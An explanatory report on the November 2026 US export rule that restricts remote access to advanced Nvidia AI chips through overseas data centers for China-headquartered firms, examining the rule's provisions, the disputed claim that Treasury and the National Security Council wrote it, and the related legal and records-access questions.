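# Who wrote the November 2026 US chip rule, and the Trump administration's divisions over Nvidia sales abroad

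## What does the November 2026 chip rule do?

The United States restricts sales of its most powerful computer chips to China, chiefly to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence there. For four years the restrictions followed the chips as physical goods. They did little about a Chinese company that left the chips in somebody else's data center in Malaysia or Singapore and rented time on them over the internet. In mid-November 2026 a bureau of the US Commerce Department set out to close that gap with a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the writing to two bodies outside Commerce: the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president and coordinates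 security policy. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's official term for artificial intelligence since the fall of 2026.)

### Export licenses and what they missed

An export license is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a particular recipient. Most American exports don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which commercial technologies require a license, rules on applications and pursues violators. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. This matters because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has them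 made largely in Taiwan.

Whether a shipment needs a license can depend on the product, the destination, the intended use or the recipient. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that the bureau distrusts, and nobody may sell them specified US goods without a license.

A license requirement can work like a ban, depending on the review policy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attaches to it. Under a "presumption of denial," applicants should expect to be refused, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. The difference can be worth billions of dollars. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the underlying controls on advanced chips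 in October 2022.

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or a cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed the position in 2014. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this meant that until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not go without a license. The reasoning is that a customer who rents a processor receives only the results of a calculation, and no hardware, software or blueprint.

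Chinese AI companies made heavy use of the gap. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that cloud providers bought servers full of Nvidia processors and leased the computing time, and that Chinese demand helped pay for a data center boom in Southeast Asia. One such provider, Singapore-based Megaspeed, is under investigation for suspected diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to a country or buyer that US rules do not allow. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story.

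On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap on that point, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). By the summer, a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent the same chips from a nearby company without one.

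### The data center control

The new rule's central provision deals with that oddity. Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia and Iran.

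Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data center is. A data center in Norway with a large Chinese tenant is covered, just as one in Malaysia is. Some early coverage got this wrong, including Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, which described limits on data centers in the embargoed countries themselves.

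BIS still regulates the chip itself, but it attached a condition about who may use the chip at its destination. It did not declare that renting out a computer is an export, so Wiley Rein's lawyers see the rule as a narrowing of the 2009 position rather than a full reversal. A data center in Virginia whose chips never leave the country therefore appears to stay outside this control, even if its customer is Chinese.

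"Significant" has a number. The law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the regulations' measure of a chip's power: roughly, the trillions of operations that the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

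$$\text{TPP} \approx 990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips.}$$

That is about 95 servers of eight chips each. For the newer and faster B200, the threshold is around 330 chips. Both numbers are small compared with the hundred thousand or more chips that some companies use to train leading models, so the threshold is high enough for a Chinese university group or a small business but too low for a serious AI developer.

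The count covers "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains the term as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

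Several other features decide how far the control reaches:

- It follows the chips after delivery. If a data center bought its chips for some innocent purpose and later starts to provide significant computing to a Chinese-headquartered company, the owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale.
- Mixing American chips into a foreign-made machine does not help. Export law normally forgives a small share of US content in a foreign product; here it does not.
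- "Commercial recommender systems", the software with which online shops and social media companies choose what to show their users, are exempt. BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.
- BIS will review applications case by case.

As written, the rule lets a Chinese company's landlord apply for permission, and the landlord may get it. Some of the rhetoric suggests a stricter rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it by saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). How tight the control is will depend on what the people reviewing the applications decide.

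Private companies must do much of the work under the rule. Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. This duty has force because "knowledge" in export law covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A seller therefore gains little protection by deliberately not asking who the tenant is.

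### Five countries, and a repeal

A second provision requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries in consultation with either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export control system, and the companies involved could be added to the Entity List.

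Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided that the exporter files reports. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, the reports are monthly and the first cycle begins on December 1. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage, because they can keep filling data centers in Malaysia with chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license.

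The rule also tightens the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 regulation, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data center chips. Chip designers now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if they or their parent companies are in certain countries.

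Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation of January 2025 that would have sorted countries into tiers and capped the computing power most of them could import. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Gayed reads the repeal as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That is true of the written rules but much less true of trade, because nobody had ever enforced the worldwide license requirement that BIS removed, and sellers to five busy markets now face a license requirement that BIS evidently intends to enforce.

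### When the rule took effect

Sources give different dates for the rule because they refer to different events. The press release is dated Sunday, November 15. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that the bureau's announcement page was dated November 16, and all the other evidence about the release also points to that Monday. Morrison Foerster says BIS filed the rule for public inspection that day, and Moolenaar said in a statement that afternoon that Commerce had acted "today". Most likely, staff prepared the press release on Sunday or misdated it.

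The rule took effect on Thursday, November 19, when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it, not when it was released. The Associated Press had reported on November 16 that it "took effect immediately", but the rule's own terms made it effective on publication. The 132-page typescript took up 30 pages in the Federal Register.

BIS could move this fast because it issued an interim final rule, which takes effect without prior public comment and which the agency can revise afterwards. Johnson reports that BIS skipped the usual notice by relying on the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US controls on commercial technology. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

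The rule has two transition periods, both starting at publication. Certain shipments already in transit get a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. Data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual, and it sounds more like a warning about the operator's next chip order than a penalty for continuing to run its current chips. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would have reason to contest them.

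### A Malaysian data center

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data center in Johor with 2,000 H200 chips and rents all of them to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer in Hangzhou. The chips add up to nearly 32 million TPP.

Before the rule, this arrangement needed no license in practice. BIS had said it would not enforce the only license requirement that applied to selling the chips to the Malaysian buyer, and the lease was not an export. Unless the work had a military or weapons use that other controls already covered, the developer in Hangzhou could train its models on chips that it would have needed a license to buy.

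Since November 19, the answer has depended on how far the deal has progressed. If the Malaysian company has yet to buy the chips, the seller needs a license on two separate grounds: the chips are going to Malaysia, and the seller knows they will provide significant computing to a company with a Chinese parent. If the chips are already running in Johor for a local bank and the operator wants to switch them to the Singapore subsidiary, the operator itself must apply for a license. If the subsidiary was already a tenant before the rule was published, the operator has until February 17.

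If the lease covered only 500 chips, the total would drop to about 8 million TPP, and the data center control would no longer apply unless a linked facility elsewhere made up the difference. New chips for Johor would still need a license because of their destination, even if the tenant used the servers only to recommend videos.

If the tenant is instead a company from Seattle, the data center control doesn't apply, and the operator can rent out the chips it already has without asking for permission. If the Seattle company takes delivery of new chips for its own data center in Malaysia, the exclusion for US companies applies and the exporter only has to report the shipment. If it only rents from the Malaysian company, a foreign firm is still receiving the new chips. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", and export regulations ordinarily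 define an end user as someone who both receives and uses the goods. A tenant that never takes delivery does not clearly qualify, so a prudent seller would apply for a license or ask BIS first. The Seattle company would also need a license to rent its own servers in Johor to the Hangzhou developer's subsidiary.

The rule is already affecting companies with arrangements of this kind. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported on November 26 that Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, and that some of Aolani's bankers had since stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. An executive at one cloud provider told the Financial Times that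 "no one knows how to apply" for the 90-day license.

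## What exactly did Commerce say about who wrote the rule?

Commerce addressed authorship in a single clause, set between dashes, in the opening sentence of its press release. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the interim final rule as "written by and at the direction of" two outside bodies, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC). The rest of the release is a few short paragraphs on the rule's purpose. It names no drafter and quotes no official from any department.

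The clause makes two claims. "Written by" means that people at Treasury and on the NSC staff drafted the text, while "at the direction of" identifies who gave the orders. Either claim could be true without the other. A White House aide can demand a rule and leave all the drafting to BIS's lawyers, and a Treasury lawyer can draft paragraphs that Commerce asked for.

The wording also leaves unclear who received the direction. Treasury and the NSC would hardly have needed to direct themselves to write something, so the clause probably means that they directed BIS to issue it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* paraphrases it that way, saying that BIS issued the rule at the direction of the two bodies. It omits the words "written by" without explanation, though a law firm's clients mostly need to know who issues the licenses.

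BIS also did not say how Treasury and the NSC divided the work. The two are very different. The NSC staff works for the president, so an instruction from the NSC may be an instruction from Trump. Treasury is a cabinet department equal in rank to Commerce, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, was in open dispute with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip sales.

### The text of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated neither claim in the rule's summary or statement of purpose. The heading lists BIS as the issuing agency. In the summary, Commerce is "establishing new rules", while in the background section, BIS is amending the regulations and "imposing restrictions". Readers with questions may call two BIS officials: Timothy Mooney, who directs the regulatory policy division, and Patrick McCartney, who directs the division for AI, computers and telecommunications.

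Commerce also credits no other department with the judgment about diversion risk in the five listed countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting only the Secretary of State, so Commerce doesn't have to consult the NSC. Treasury has no role in the procedure, even if its officials wrote the provision.

None of this refutes the press release, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the same wording no matter who made the decision. In January 2026 BIS wrote that it "is revising its license review policy" for chips such as the H200, although Trump had personally announced that change the month before. In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), BIS "imposes" a pause on a rule about affiliates of blacklisted companies, although Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed on that pause in a trade truce. The signature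 on such a document is no better guide to authorship, since it identifies the official who issues the rule, not the people who drafted it.

The technical content is more informative. The November rule changes ten parts of the federal regulations and takes up thirty pages of the Federal Register, compared with three parts and six pages for the January rule. The November rule's drafters had to fit a new control into a dense set of existing ones and rework the presumptions that chip factories apply to their customers. They also had to remove most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keep some pieces, including, according to Morrison Foerster, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the provision that brings foreign-made chips under US control.

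That is work for people who use the rulebook every day. Treasury has specialists in related subjects, because it administers financial sanctions and the limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and NSC staff often come from the agencies that handle export controls. Still, Treasury and the NSC are very unlikely to have produced the whole typescript without BIS. If "written by" is accurate, Treasury and NSC officials most likely wrote the main provisions, or rewrote them late in the process, and BIS's staff did much of the rest.

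### How unusual the wording was

Press releases from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually present a rule as the bureau's own. *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, from 2024, opens with the statement that BIS "has published" an interim final rule, and credits no outside author. When Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, its release quoted Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Nobody at Commerce put their name to the November 2026 announcement.

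Two releases are too few to show that BIS has never credited another department. Other departments regularly comment on export rules before BIS issues them, so thanking them for their help would not have been surprising, but attributing the writing itself to them is different. The Washington Post article *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) also called the wording unusual.

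By early December, the home page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule in nearly the same sentences as the press release, but without the clause about Treasury and the NSC. The omission is far from a retraction, since home page notices leave out most details, but it suggests that BIS saw no need to keep repeating the clause.

### Drafting from August to November

The project began months before BIS released the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*, from August 2026, described a "small group" that had been at work in the preceding weeks. This is consistent with the press release but doesn't confirm it, because the group could have been based at Treasury, the NSC or Commerce, or drawn from all of them.

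A second report is harder to reconcile with the clause. On about November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was completing the rule. It added that the move could help the department push back on criticism. In this account, Commerce was doing the work and stood to get the credit, but a few days later it credited someone else.

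On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. The next day, Bessent complained on CNBC that Commerce "has the pen", a Washington expression for controlling a document's text. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) makes clear that he was discussing only the proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, though newspapers have since quoted the remark as a complaint about chip restrictions in general. The remark is therefore no evidence that Commerce drafted the remote access rule. But it makes the press release more striking, because the release, dated two days after the remark, credited Bessent's own department with writing the rule.

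The Information's second report and the press release can both be true. "Finalizing" a rule includes legal review, formatting, clearance and filing, and BIS has to do much of this for any change to its own regulations, whoever supplied the text. A draft from Treasury and the NSC could already have been at Commerce on November 12. BIS may also have had its own draft, which Treasury and the NSC rewrote over the weekend. Or BIS's staff may have written most of the rule, in which case the clause overstates what the other two did.

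BIS filed the rule only four days after Huang's resignation, too soon for anyone to have conceived and written it in response. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal, which can be right about the timing of the release but not about the origin of the text. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and also a sign of the Huang affair's influence on policy. Both descriptions are true if the affair prompted the release of a document that already existed.

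The Post article supports this. Waldvogel and colleagues write that the White House "ordered" Commerce to crack down only hours before Trump spoke to reporters on Monday, November 16. They don't attribute the statement and may have inferred the order from the press release, so it may not be independent evidence. If the White House did give Commerce an order that weekend, it was to issue a rule that somebody had already written.

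### The official responses

Commerce and Treasury did not respond to the Post's separate requests for comment, according to Waldvogel and colleagues. Matthew Middleton, a White House spokesperson, said the rule would help ensure that advanced chips went to American AI companies and not to "Chinese shell companies". He did not address questions about divisions in the cabinet, and in that reply he neither endorsed nor corrected Commerce's account of the rule's origin.

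Bessent spoke about chips again on November 20. Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports his view that sales of older Nvidia chips to China need no further limits. He could hold that view and still have pushed hard for a rule on renting advanced chips, so it doesn't show who wrote the rule.

Representative John Moolenaar credited the rule to Commerce, which had just declined credit for it. The statement from the Select Committee on the CCP calls the regulation a "Commerce Rule" and doesn't mention Treasury or the NSC. Moolenaar was naming the issuing agency, as most news coverage did, and had no evident reason to discuss who drafted the rule.

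### Why Commerce might have put it that way

The simplest explanation is that the clause is true. The best argument for this is that the statement gave others credit for a tough measure when Commerce badly needed to look tough itself. That week, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported former officials' allegations that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, and members of Congress were pressing Lutnick to explain its record. Commerce could have answered them by pointing to a new restriction on Chinese access to chips, so it would not normally invent a story in which other people did the work.

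Commerce might tell such a story if it disliked the rule, and Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, believes that it did. He told the Post that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". McGuire served in the Biden administration, whose AI Diffusion Rule the Trump administration had thrown out. He was interpreting a published sentence, not reporting what happened inside the department. His interpretation does agree with the Post's report that Trump had earlier directed Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips, and that Lutnick had resisted, arguing that they would start a trade war with China.

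McGuire reads the clause as Commerce's way of telling chip companies and Beijing whom to blame. The timing was delicate because Trump, Bessent and Lutnick were about to fly to Asia together for trade talks, including a meeting with Xi. The clause may also have been a retort to Bessent's remark about the pen. But the rest of the release defends the rule in conventional terms, with no hint of reluctance. The clause could be true even if McGuire is right, since Commerce could distance itself from the rule by telling the truth about it.

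Another possibility is that Treasury or the White House insisted on the credit. Bessent had just blamed Commerce on national television for delay, and he stood to gain from an official record that Treasury had acted. But Treasury's press office could have claimed the credit when the Post asked it directly, and Treasury did not answer. The clause also didn't help the White House, because it made public, in an official statement, a quarrel that the White House spokesperson then avoided discussing.

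The press release also gets the Treasury's name wrong, which counts slightly against this theory. It says "Department of Treasury" instead of "Department of the Treasury", an error that Wiley Rein's lawyers silently corrected. Treasury officials who had demanded the clause, or even checked it, would probably have caught the mistake. The sentence looks more like one that somebody at Commerce wrote in a hurry, so it may be unwise to read too much into the exact difference between "written by" and "at the direction of".

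The claim about direction is more believable than the claim about drafting. It fits Lutnick's reported resistance, the pressure from Bessent and how quickly the rule came out after Huang resigned. The claim about drafting is probably true of some of the text, but it is doubtful that it's true of all of it. A wish to keep some distance from the rule explains the clause better than a demand for credit does, though this is an inference from the circumstances and nobody involved has been quoted confirming it. The earlier drafts, and the messages the three bodies sent each other with them, would show who wrote which provisions. Morrison Foerster's lawyers mention predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy, and a committee could ask for those documents.

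## Can Treasury and the National Security Council write a Commerce rule?

Treasury and National Security Council officials may draft an export rule, but neither body can issue one on its own authority under the Export Control Reform Act. The legal test is who adopted the text and whether Congress gave that official the power to adopt it. Commerce adopted the November rule in its own name. If people outside the department wrote it, that departed from normal practice but would give a legal challenge very little support.

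### How an export rule is normally made

The Export Control Reform Act, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, provides that "the President shall control" exports, reexports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction. It assigns the daily work to the Secretary of Commerce, who acts "on behalf of the President" and consults the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". The secretary keeps the lists of controlled items and of dangerous foreign parties, requires licenses, and can attach conditions to them.

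Treasury isn't among the departments that the secretary must consult, but the secretary can include it "as appropriate". Under the act, the president must also rely on several departments, "including through delegations", for advice on new export regulations, among other things. Presidents divided these powers among departments long before 2018. An executive order issued under the 1969 export law and reprinted in the U.S. Code delegated most of them to the Secretary of Commerce and one, concerning foreign support for terrorists, to the Secretary of State.

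BIS normally does the drafting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied three chip rules from October 2022 and October 2023. GAO's December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, lists the roles of seven departments, and only Commerce's role included drafting. BIS started on the first rule in spring 2022. Semiconductor specialists at the Energy Department helped with the science, and a committee of industry and government experts advised on how to limit market disruption.

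The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, then examined the drafts and asked Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury to review them too. After such a review, a senior BIS official signs the final text and the bureau sends it to the Federal Register. BIS released the first chip rule on October 7, 2022, and the Federal Register published it six days later.

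Under the U.S. Code, the president must also notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before any change to the export regulations, and explain the change's "intent and rationale".

Treasury usually gets involved at the OMB stage, when it comments on a draft that BIS has already written. The NSC can get involved much earlier, while departments are still arguing about the policy. Congress gave the Treasury secretary a seat on the NSC in 2017 but has never given one to the commerce secretary, who attends only if the president wishes. If the November rule was developed in the NSC, Scott Bessent had a stronger formal position there than Howard Lutnick.

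GAO was describing how officials had handled three particular rules. Nothing in the act reserves drafting to Commerce.

### The Entity List

Commerce follows a different procedure when it puts a company on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee decides on every addition, removal and change. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* shows the same rules in August 2026.

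Treasury has a seat on the committee, but GAO found that it only joins discussions and provides information and does not vote. The four voting members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, so the last three can together list a company over Commerce's objection.

Commerce therefore has no veto, but it controls when a proposal reaches the committee. Any member department can propose a company, but must send the proposal to the Commerce chair, who circulates it to the others. The committee then has 30 days to vote, unless all members agree to wait. The regulation sets no deadline for the chair to circulate the proposal.

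The appeals process doesn't clearly solve this. A department that dislikes "the outcome of the vote" can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. If the chair never circulates the proposal, there is no vote and so no outcome to appeal. Commerce officials also chair both appeal bodies, although each decides by majority. After the departments agree to list a company, BIS still has to draft the notice.

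The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained that only the chair can bring a listing to a vote. Its main example was Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, asked Commerce to list the company in 2021, and by the committee's count BIS took nearly two years to do it. The case shows that listings can stall, but it doesn't prove that Commerce alone caused this delay. Other departments may also have hesitated, and the committee was campaigning to take power away from BIS.

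Bessent's remark that Commerce "has the pen" on Megaspeed thus fairly described the procedure, but it left out the president, who is at the top of the appeals process and holds the underlying power. Commerce can delay a proposal only as long as the White House allows it.

Treasury has even less say over the case-by-case license reviews on which the November rule depends, so other departments will decide which data centers get permission even if Treasury wrote the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes an interagency process that BIS chairs, with Defense, State and Energy taking part. If they disagree about an application, it goes to a committee whose chair, a career BIS employee, can usually decide alone. In fiscal year 2019, that committee made 179 decisions without a consensus, and 23 of them went against the majority, according to figures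 BIS gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

### Who may give the order

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a president can dictate a decision that Congress assigned to a department head. Some say the president can, while others say the president can only press the official and, if that fails, dismiss them. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about power plant pollution, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit accepted that White House pressure could legitimately change a rule's content, provided that the evidence supported the result.

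This argument barely applies to export controls, because Congress gave the power to the president as well as to the secretary. The appeals judge Patricia Millett (2022) wrote that the act "empowered the President and the Secretary of Commerce" to control exports. Trump was therefore entitled to insist on a rule on remote access even if Lutnick didn't want one.

The NSC has no authority of its own over a department, so its instruction would bind Lutnick only if it came from the president. Treasury has no such authority either, so if it "directed" the rule without the president's backing, Lutnick could lawfully have refused.

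Treasury could not simply have published the rule itself, either. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most of Treasury's sanctions, among the laws that restrict exports. To act alone, Treasury would have needed the president to declare an emergency under that law or formally delegate his export powers to the department.

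### Could Commerce give its power away?

An agency generally can't let an outside body make a decision that Congress entrusted to the agency. In the leading case, *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for passing certain decisions to state commissions. The court held that officials may delegate to their own subordinates but need permission from Congress to delegate to outside bodies. Officials may take advice and information from anyone, as long as they don't rubber-stamp what they receive.

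A chip company could try to apply this doctrine to the November rule by arguing that Commerce signed a document that Treasury and the NSC had written and decided on. The press release would be the company's best evidence. But state commissions answer to state governments, while Treasury, the NSC and Commerce all answer to the president, who holds the power at issue. Congress also expressly allowed the president to rely on other agency heads.

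Commerce also kept some decisions for itself. BIS will rule on the license applications, and Johnson reports that Lutnick made the finding about diversion risk in the five listed countries. A court would be unlikely to call that a surrender of power, even if someone else had drafted the finding for Lutnick's approval.

The rule is easier to challenge over consultation than over authorship. The act requires the commerce secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy, and the press release mentions none of them. The omission proves little, because a press release doesn't normally list everyone an agency has consulted. The secretaries of those three departments also belong to the NSC, as the trial court noted in *Main Street Legal Services, Inc. v. National Security Council*. If the rule went through the council's usual meetings, their departments probably gave their views there.

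### What a court would be willing to review

A court may be unable to hear even a good argument against the rule. Most federal rules fall under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to seek public comment first and lets courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". But Congress exempted functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from both the rulemaking and judicial review provisions, with narrow exceptions.

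The previous export law, found in an earlier part of the U.S. Code, had nearly the same exemption, but Congress also said there that it wanted export rules published in proposed form, with a chance for public comment, whenever practicable. Congress left that statement out of the equivalent section of the 2018 act. Commerce therefore didn't need an emergency to put the November rule into effect immediately.

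A company can still claim that an agency violated the Constitution or acted "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made an ultra vires claim after Commerce put it on the Entity List in July 2020 over alleged forced labor. It asked a court to suspend the listing. The D.C. Circuit (2022) recounts that the trial judge refused because the company was unlikely to succeed. The appeals court upheld that decision, according to MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case* (2022).

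To win such a claim, a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear and mandatory prohibition, not just that it misread the law. No provision of the Export Control Reform Act prohibits Treasury or the NSC from drafting a rule. As of January 2024, staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee knew of no Chinese company that had ever won a court case against the government over an Entity List designation.

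Companies may have somewhat better prospects on other issues. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Moloney (2025) argues in *BIS Meets Loper Bright* that this is a particular concern for agencies such as BIS, which relies heavily on broad terms like "national security" when it adds companies to the Entity List. Her argument is limited because the Court based *Loper Bright* on the judicial review provisions from which export controls are exempt. Still, a judge who reaches the merits has less reason than before to accept BIS's view of its own powers.

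A data center operator with a good lawyer would therefore probably argue that Congress let Commerce control where chips go and what they are used for, but not who may rent time on them, or it would dispute BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier projects. The operator could raise those arguments in its defense if the government fined or prosecuted it. It would probably say little about who drafted the rule. The press release might provide background, but it is unlikely to decide the case.

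### Why the NSC's papers are hard to get

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request drafts and other records from federal agencies, but the NSC doesn't count as an agency under the act.

In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), a suit by the journalist Scott Armstrong, a research library and others, the D.C. Circuit held that the NSC was not an "agency". An agency must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act and preserve its papers under the Federal Records Act. Judge Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the NSC lacks enough authority independent of the president. Judge Tatel dissented, objecting that the NSC had complied with the Freedom of Information Act under presidents Ford, Carter, Reagan and Bush and had declared itself exempt only while the case was pending.

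The Justice Department had also changed its position, after concluding in 1978 that the law covered the NSC because a congressional report named the council. In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, required the person requesting the records to show that the NSC is an agency, and reached the same result as *Armstrong*.

Somebody might try again because of the November press release. If the NSC wrote a regulation and directed a department to issue it, it was doing more than advising. The obvious reply is that the council's staff were passing on the president's wishes, and courts have accepted that description of its work before.

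NSC papers are mostly presidential records, which go to the National Archives when a president leaves office. The public can start requesting them five years later, which for Trump's current term is January 2034. The outgoing president can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years, in this case until January 2041.

Commerce and Treasury are more promising places to look. Both are agencies, so the information law covers their copies of any drafts and emails they exchanged with the NSC. They can withhold classified material and internal deliberations, which probably include most drafts. But an agency sued over a refusal normally has to give the court a list of what it is withholding, often with dates, authors and recipients. That list could be almost as useful as the documents for finding out who wrote the rule.

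The OMB review may also have produced a record of changes to the rule. Under a 1993 executive order, an agency is supposed to identify the substantive changes made to a rule after it submitted the draft to OMB. If BIS did so for the November rule, that record would show any substantive rewriting during the review, but not any text Treasury supplied before it began.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2025

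The NSC was involved in chip rules well before 2026. BIS officials told GAO that information from the NSC in January 2022 helped shape the first chip controls, which they began developing that spring. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies and would seek as large a lead as possible. BIS later described his comments as a preview of the rule it issued that October.

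In 2022 the White House set an aim and its top security official announced it publicly, but according to BIS, the bureau's own staff turned it into a regulation. BIS officials were describing their own work and had some reason to present the bureau as the author. But GAO also interviewed the other six departments and credited none of them with drafting.

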